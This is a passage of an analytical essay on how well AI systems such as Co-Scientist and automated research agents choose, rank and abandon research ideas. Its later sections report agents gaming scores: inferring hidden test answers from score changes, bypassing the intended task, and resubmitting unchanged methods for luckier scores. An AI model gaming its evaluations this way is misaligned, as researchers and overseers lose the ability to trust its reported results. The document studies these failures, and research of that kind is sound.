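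Experts also compared Co-Scientist's output with that of other models on 11 research goals. They preferred Co-Scientist's, and their preferences seemed to agree with the ratings, but Gottweis and Natarajan note that the sample was small. The study by Si and colleagues also showed that experts' opinions of untested ideas can be a weak guide to results.

On a larger set of 15 goals, the ratings of the system's ideas rose with computing time and eventually passed those of the experts' best guesses. The system assigned these ratings itself, so they may have risen partly because its ideas became better suited to its own way of grading.

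### Results from the laboratory

The developers and their partners tried Co-Scientist on three biomedical problems. For the first, an aggressive blood cancer called acute myeloid leukaemia, the system proposed existing drugs and other compounds. Gottweis and Natarajan describe three new candidates and report that the suggested drugs reduced the survival of leukaemia cells at concentrations relevant to treatment.

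One of the three was KIRA6, which blocks an enzyme involved in cells' response to stress. Nobody had tested it against this cancer before. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Thakur's *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (2026) reports that researchers tested selected candidates on four types of leukaemia cell, and KIRA6 worked best on one type and less well on two others. These were experiments on cells in a dish, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

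The leukaemia results are good evidence that Co-Scientist can propose ideas worth testing, but they provide little evidence about how well it ranks them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that expert scientists guided the work and decided which experiments took priority, so the successes reflect the experts' selection as well as the system's. To find out whether a high rank predicts success, the researchers would also have to test low-ranked candidates.

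The second problem was liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and this time a human expert picked drugs too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher with decades of experience, picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced fibrosis and promoted regeneration. The difference could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs would work no matter who picked them, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

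The full experiment gives a slightly better basis for comparison. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports tests of 25 drugs on organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human cells. The five that worked were two that Co-Scientist had recommended and three that researchers already knew could reduce fibrosis. Three drugs drawn at random from the 25 would include at least two of those five only about 9% of the time. The comparison is still rough because not all the other drugs were rival predictions.

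PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the team had also asked Co-Scientist to focus on epigenomic mechanisms, which are chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. All five successful drugs reduced changes in how the DNA is packaged, so some of the credit belongs to whoever chose that focus.

The reported success rate also changed. Gottweis and Natarajan wrote in February 2025 that all the treatments Co-Scientist had suggested showed promising activity. In May, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) put the figure at two out of three in *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*.

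Only the third problem allowed a direct check of a rank against a known answer. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance, but had not yet published the result. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top-ranked explanation was the one his team had reached, that genetic elements in the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species.

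Co-Scientist could not have copied the answer, which was unpublished, although it could draw on decades of earlier literature. A single case is weak evidence that the ranking works, because if a list of five explanations includes the right one, a random order puts it first one time in five. The team also spent much of its decade proving the explanation, which Co-Scientist did not do.

Experts chose the starting question in all three tests, and the drug hypotheses were fairly simple. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes their form as "this drug will work for that". Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observed in a *Nature* commentary that the hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Such recombination could still be valuable for selection, since a laboratory may benefit more from a good choice among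 known drugs than from a new theory.

Other reports of laboratory success have the same selection problem. *Hakken* (2026) describes a system that predicts undiscovered links between biological entities such as genes. Biomedical experts picked three of its predictions to test because they seemed interesting and relevant, and the experiments supported two. As with the leukaemia drugs, this result doesn't show how many of the predictions the experts didn't pick would have held up.

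### 108 strategies for one protein

A case from the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, shows in more detail how Co-Scientist rejects ideas. Elie Dolgin reported it in a *Nature* feature in September 2026, but the details here come from a retelling by the news site Infobae.

Anna Pertl, a doctoral student, wanted a way to attack MYC, a protein that is not properly regulated in most cancers and that drug developers have struggled to target for decades. Her laboratory studies clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene. One evening in July, she gave Co-Scientist the problem. By morning, it had read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one.

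The remaining strategy was to stick the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like it. Others, including a company that Pertl's supervisor had co-founded, had been trying to dissolve the clusters instead.

Infobae's account mentions no laboratory test of this idea. The idea survived Co-Scientist's own criticism and surprised two people who know the field, but neither fact is evidence that it would work against cancer.

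Before the run, Pertl and Overholt had spent almost an hour correcting the system's interpretation of the problem. It had treated the clusters as the drug rather than the target, and as always switching genes on, although some switch them off. Without the corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem. The tournament could not have fixed this, because comparing two strategies that share a misunderstanding still produces a winner.

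*Position* (2026), a paper about scientists working with AI agents, describes a similar case in mathematics. A theorist using Gemini 3 Pro to write up a result noticed early on that the draft left out relevant earlier work and relied on a false assumption. The paper concludes that the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading manuscript without an expert. In both cases, the person had to know enough to see that a fluent account of the problem was wrong. A student new to the field might have accepted it and then trusted the ranking.

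### What counts as viable

Some weeks later, Pertl repeated the request but added the time limit and budget of a doctoral project. Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

The simplest explanation is that the first run did not account for time or money, and the surviving strategy was too slow or expensive for one student. However, language models can give different answers to the same request, so the second run might have returned nothing even without the new limits. Pertl would need to repeat both versions several times to separate the effect of the limits from this variation.

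If the limits were the reason, the second result is not evidence against the biology. An idea that takes five years and fails nine times in ten may suit a company with many projects, but it could leave a student without a thesis. The harm done by dropping a good idea or continuing a bad one depends on who is doing the work. A verdict of "not viable" is therefore hard to use unless it comes with a reason. A strategy rejected because it contradicts known biology should be dropped, but one rejected because it needs an expensive instrument might need only a collaborator or a first experiment that fits the budget.

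A system could keep these apart by ranking ideas on scientific merit first, then applying the practical limits and recording which limit removed each idea. A researcher could then see what an extra year or a larger grant would make possible, and correct any limit the system had misjudged. Such mistakes are likely, since automated judges in the study by Chen and colleagues matched researchers least well on feasibility. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, told *Nature* that the experimental protocols AI produces are usually not very good and resemble recipes.

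Practical limits can also help shape a proposal from the start. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), by Samuel Schmidgall and a large Google team, describes an extended version of Co-Scientist that worked with real laboratory equipment. Within minutes, it adapted recipes for growing thin semiconductor films to one laboratory's constraints, and researchers then grew single layers of three materials on the first attempt. This is good evidence that the system can account for limits when they are specific and the goal is clear. It is weaker evidence that the system can select the better recipe, because the alternatives might also have worked.

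The same team had Co-Scientist design a safe way to make MXenes, a family of layered materials, in a partly automated reactor. The experiment produced a layered material that resembles the intended one, but the team still needs to confirm its atomic structure to know whether the plan succeeded.

### Rejected ideas and slow experiments

Rejecting 107 of 108 strategies does not show that a judge is skilled, even though it looks like the opposite of the approval bias that Ho and colleagues found. Their strict prompt showed that a judge can be strict without being skilled. Suppose that 5 of the 108 strategies would work. A perfect judge that keeps only one will keep a strategy that works, but will still reject four others that would. A judge that keeps one at random also rejects 107, but has less than a 5% chance of keeping one that works.

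Finding out requires running the rejected options, as Kanke did with short computer experiments. That is rarely possible in a laboratory, where testing all 107 could take longer than a doctorate. Testing a small random sample would be more realistic, but it reveals little unless some of the rejected strategies work. If five of them were tested and all failed, up to 45% of the rejected strategies could still be good, because at that rate five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. It would take 29 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that fewer than 10% were good.

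Reports of successes do not show how often Co-Scientist's ideas succeed, because ideas that fail seldom get coverage. One such report, Galileo's *Ecco Co-Scientist, il “torneo” per scienziati (artificiali) di Google*, describes a group in Edinburgh whose experiments supported Co-Scientist's explanation of why a liver drug helps only some patients.

The shortage of results also makes it harder to improve the system. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate solution almost immediately. A biomedical test is slow and costly, and its result may answer only part of the question, so a system has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

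Calibration is particularly hard to check because doing so requires the outcomes of many forecasts. A laboratory that tests five hypotheses a year would need six years to collect 30 outcomes. Vivek Natarajan, who leads work on Co-Scientist, wants models to indicate when they lack the relevant knowledge, but Google DeepMind describes calibrating confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

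However, even a few results can improve the next choice. Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses laboratory data, and its developers used it to look for treatments for a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. After the first experiments, it proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil. Clinical Laboratory International reports that ripasudil increased this clearing 1.89-fold compared with untreated controls and did better than an earlier candidate. One improvement after one round could be luck, but Robin could at least base its second choice on evidence that was not in the literature.

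Faster laboratories would help, and Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated ones. Automation suits only some fields, however, and cannot make cells grow faster. Google DeepMind is also paying independent scientists to test hypotheses that agents helped to produce. If those scientists tested some low-ranked hypotheses as well as high-ranked ones, they could measure whether the ranking predicts success.

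Better records would cost much less. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose the experiments while an AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. The record could also include every rejected hypothesis, with its rank and the reason for rejecting it. Other laboratories will test some of these hypotheses independently, and their published results would show whether the rejections were right.

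## Whole projects and the claims of autonomous research

Co-Scientist mostly leaves laboratory work to people. In AI research, an agent can also run the experiments, so it can take a project from a question to a written result and make every tactical choice along the way. Two groups tested this in 2026 by giving agents several days and thousands of dollars. A team based mainly at Princeton had agents work on open-ended questions, and experts rejected both papers the agents wrote. Anthropic's agents worked on a problem with a clear score and did far better than two human researchers.

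### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question, and the paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission. The agents could not have found the answers online or in their training data, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

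The method avoids two weaknesses of sending AI-written papers to blind peer review. A developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Acceptance is also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was whether a language model's personality can be treated as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The other question, from a group that included researchers in Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers for those data.

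Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

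The authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the TabPFN paper got 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents went wrong when they had to decide what the results meant and what to do next.

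### Dropping ideas on thin evidence

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in small tests with artificial changes to the data and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot support such a general claim.

A failure in a small test is weak evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being good, and a small test passes 30% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. If the idea fails, the chance that it is good is still:

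(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%

A larger test that passes 90% of good ideas would lower that chance to about 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but an agent with most of its budget unspent could have run the larger test.

The personality agent settled on an approach too early for a different reason. It planned to compare three methods over roughly 42 hours, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from one and stopped exploring without trying the other two. Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

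Kirgis and colleagues had seen this habit in pilot runs and tried to prevent it. They barred the agents from writing a paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent, a helper the main agent can call on, judged the exploration sufficient. The rule did not solve the problem. They also had Claude Fable 5 revise the scaffold using the pilot results, and it made broad changes based on a single run. Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar weakness in TasteVal, where Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to luck.

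### Warnings that did not change the plan

The agents received many warnings. A reviewing subagent read each draft without seeing the rest of the project, and the agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews raised many of the same faults that the human authors pointed out, including the personality agent's use of hand-picked traits.

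The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, partly because the reviews listed the most damaging faults among many small ones and the agents gave them all similar weight. They also trusted the most lenient outside tool too much. An assistant that flags a weak approach may therefore need to say which objection would justify starting again, because a long list of fair criticisms is easy to answer one at a time without changing the plan.

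These reviews are not good evidence that AI reviewers can recognise weak research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. GPT-5.4 rejected everything under the strict prompt in *SoundnessBench*. The subagent was also more lenient than the human authors and usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that they rejected outright.

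The agents corrected themselves well on smaller questions. The personality agent tested a rival method under equal conditions and accepted that the result overturned its main claim. The TabPFN agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked the statistics and found an error. Neither agent questioned its whole project in the same way. They could have given a new subagent the original question without the record of failed approaches, but they rarely used subagents to start over.

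They also stopped with more than half of their model budgets unspent. One declared its project complete hours before the deadline and shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again, when a person would probably have kept working.

### Other explanations for the rejections

To check whether OpenClaw was limiting the agents, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one on a larger scale. It did improve on the earlier work by finding a dataset with real changes in the data, but its experiments were still too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no new contribution in its paper.

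The evidence is thin, since it comes from two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical that runaway AI progress is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. No human researchers were given the same six days, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a top conference's standard, but not how far they fell short of a person working in the same time.

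The collaborators also disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their first interpretation of the evidence. If the agents lack creativity, someone else must supply better alternatives, but if they are locked in, restarting them without their old notes may be enough.

### A project with a clear score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project on weak-to-strong supervision, or training a capable model with answers from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. In April 2026, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it. They shared findings in a forum and could send any method to a server for a score.

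The score is the "performance gap recovered". If *W* is the weak model's performance, *C* is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers, and *S* is what it achieves after training on the weak model's answers, then:

score = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reached 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means it reached 79.4%.

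In the study, two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. The result is good evidence of what many agents can achieve together on such a problem, but it does not show that an agent makes better choices than a researcher with the same number of attempts.

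Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role humans had played. That role was substantial, since people chose the problem, designed the score and gave each agent a different starting point.

### How a score can stand in for judgement

A researcher without a reliable score has to judge whether an idea is worth trying, whether a result is strong enough to build on, and when to give up. If the score is reliable and each attempt takes few resources, an agent can try ideas and keep whichever scores best.

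Suppose only 2% of an agent's ideas work, but it can test 150 of them. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work 10% of the time but who can test only four, has a 34% chance. Anthropic makes the same argument without the numbers, suggesting that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a simpler test that also suits this kind of search. Its models were given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run faster while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

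The argument fails if the score often passes bad ideas. In the example, 3 of the 150 ideas would work on average. If the score wrongly passed 5% of the other 147, the agent would have about 7 false successes alongside its 3 real ones. Someone would then need a separate test to tell them apart, so Anthropic expects that evaluating results may become a bigger obstacle than thinking of ideas.

Agents may also look for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to pick that answer. Another ran code to find out whether it worked, although the strong model was supposed to predict this. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that an agent worked out the hidden test answers by submitting guesses and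 watching how the score changed. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, so people still had to judge which scores counted.

Many attempts help less if they are alike. Anthropic gave each agent a vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though their score was still almost triple the human one. Giving them a detailed workflow also hurt their results. The agents evidently needed help to try different ideas, much like those in Tang and Yang's study, but did better when they chose their own experiments.

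### When the method leaves the test

A method that scores well on one set of models and data may not work elsewhere. The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. When Anthropic tried the best one on other tasks, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. According to The Decoder, performance improved by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic tested only one method, with a simple way of scoring, so the result does not prove that the agents' ideas are useless in production. But Anthropic warns that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given. A researcher who knows what matters in a production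 model might have flagged the method earlier, whereas the agents had no reason to do so, given how they were scored.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in the full report on the study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that automating "this kind of research is already practical". The results support this if "this kind" means research with a score that is quick to compute and that people have checked. The same research would be harder to automate without such a score. In TasteVal, Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule.

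*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes many important tasks that are hard to define and supervise. It warns that agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If a project fails, researchers at least know that the problem remains open, but an unnoticed error could persuade them that they have solved it.

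### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a broader score. Agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

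The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the experimenters measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4. One that closes 90%, 30% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores zero, so an agent cannot succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

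Giving the agents several benchmarks helped their methods transfer. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not transfer. Choosing several good benchmarks therefore partly replaced a researcher's judgement about whether a result is likely to hold elsewhere.

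The agents could also change course when they had a score to guide them. On jailbreaks and on hiding uncertainty, they switched from training on example answers to training on preferences between answers once that scored better. This decision was easier than the one Kirgis and colleagues' agents faced, because the alternative was a well-known method and already had the higher score. On other problems the agents hardly varied their methods, and 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they did, unlike in the April study.

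### Human ideas without a second attempt

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose their own training methods. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30, covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of about 150 and so probably benefited from some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. Experienced people's first guesses are evidently unreliable here too, and being able to test and revise ideas may matter more than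 who has them. Comparing the researchers' ideas with each agent's first attempt would have separated judgement from the benefit of repeated testing.

In another experiment, 30 groups of agents that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that began without one. This suggests that a person's choice of starting method added little once people had chosen the behaviours and the benchmarks. It does not show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try, and all of them had read the same literature.

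The experimenters found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. An honest researcher can mistake a lucky score for an improvement, but these agents were deliberately relying on that mistake.

In a test closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting Opus model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more promising than the April result on Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its search, and the audit covered only the ten chosen behaviours. Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

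The version of the study on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out the words "well-characterized" from the paper's title. That restriction is important because agents cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also expect that some failures will appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Agents cannot try hundreds of ideas with such slow feedback, so they want future agents to be better at predicting which ideas will work and deciding when to stop an experiment early. These tactical choices were less important in their own study because agents could get a score quickly.

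### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person a few days. By March 2028, the company aims to have an automated AI researcher that would do more of the work itself.

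The definition implies some tactical skill, since nobody can specify every step of a task that takes days. But people still choose the question, because the task must be "well-defined", and "under human direction" doesn't specify how many of the tactical choices they also make. OpenAI states that its staff still set research priorities and "judge which ideas and results to pursue".

How often people step in is the best clue to how much direction agents need. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. These tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

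A success rate that includes tasks where researchers intervened partly measures the researchers' judgement. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, and people intervened in 33 of the 60. The agents completed only 27 without help, though they might have finished some of the other 33 anyway. An intervention could also be minor, such as granting access to a file, or it could rescue the project by telling the agent to abandon its approach. Only the second kind is evidence about how well the agent recognises a weak line of inquiry, but an overall success rate combines the two.

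OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using categories from the research organisation Epoch AI. One category, high-level planning, covers decisions about what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, though agent use had grown in every category since January. This fits OpenAI's statement that people make the main decisions, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

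OpenAI's researchers are also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, possibly in part because they have more computing power. Running more experiments can make up for weaker judgement when the results are easy to score, as in Anthropic's April study. When results are hard to score, people have more of them to interpret and more decisions to make about what to continue.

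### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Later in September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based this figure on internal work records, including messages between staff. The company rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The table shows the most relevant levels. The AL3 figure comes from subtracting the 26% from the more than 90% of work that Raj reports at AL3 or above in *AI is now building AI*.

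| Level | Division of work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | more than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | none |

In ordinary speech, someone who "leads" a research project usually helps decide what it is about. At AL4, a person decides this by writing the prompt, and Claude works out how to carry out the project. The claim therefore implies that Claude makes many tactical choices in about a quarter of the work, but not that it chose the questions, which the definition includes only at AL5.

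The percentage also doesn't measure how good those choices were. A supervisor might approve nearly everything because Claude's decisions are sound, or because checking them takes too long. If Claude pursues a weak approach to the end without anyone redirecting it, the work could still count as AL4.

The rise from under 1% is too large to dismiss, but part of it could come from Claude being given new tasks rather than taking over existing ones. Suppose a team does 100 tasks and Claude leads one of them. If the team then gives Claude 34 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 35 of 134, or 26%, without taking over any more of the original work. How much this matters depends on how the index weights tasks. In June, Anthropic described one such addition to its workload, more than 800 software fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

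### Seeing when an approach is a dead end

The June publication also contains the developers' clearest statement about weak lines of inquiry. Anthropic wrote that people are still ahead, for now, in research taste and judgement, such as picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and seeing "when an approach is a dead end".

Anthropic's statement is an opinion, not a measurement. The company's replay of research detours cannot test it, because the experimenters had already found the point where each session went wrong. The shadow evaluations support it more directly, since both agents received repeated warnings and neither restarted its project. In the August study, agents did replace methods that were falling behind, but they could see from the score when to do so. The statement is therefore most convincing for research in which no number shows that an approach has stopped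 working.

The June publication seems more favourable elsewhere, reporting that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another Claude model judging success. In one example, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, finishing in about two hours what would normally take two to three days. The task was open-ended in the sense that nobody had told Claude where to look, but after each test it could see whether the job crashed or ran, a clear signal that the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested did not have.

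Anthropic gives two reasons why poor judgement may not hold AI research back for long. Research taste could be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. And most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a model that never develops taste could still speed up research a great deal while people choose the direction.

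The second reason depends on how much important research has a clear score. If most of it does, agents can compensate for weak judgement by making many attempts, and the failures in the shadow evaluations matter less. They matter much more if the main advances depend on reframing a question or knowing when to distrust a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended in this way.

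### Checking the claims from outside

Outsiders will find this hard to settle because the developers hold most of the data. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much automation happens in practice, and propose additional measures, such as how research spending is divided between labour and capital.

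In an outside review in May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the wording and framing of its questions, and noted from its own earlier research that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

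That last criticism also applies to anyone who reads the later claims and concludes that little has changed because people still control the research questions. Agents could make research much faster even if people choose every question. They could also make it faster without making it better directed, if staff have less time to notice which of their many projects are no longer worthwhile.

Anthropic's index uses work records, so it avoids some of the problems METR found with the survey, but Anthropic still produces the figures itself. Raj reports that the company plans to have independent evaluators monitor key measures. The evaluators could learn more about tactical judgement by examining projects that changed direction or ended early, and recording whether the agent or a person first saw the need to do so. They would also have to examine projects that ran to the end, since a weak approach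 that nobody questioned would leave no intervention to record.
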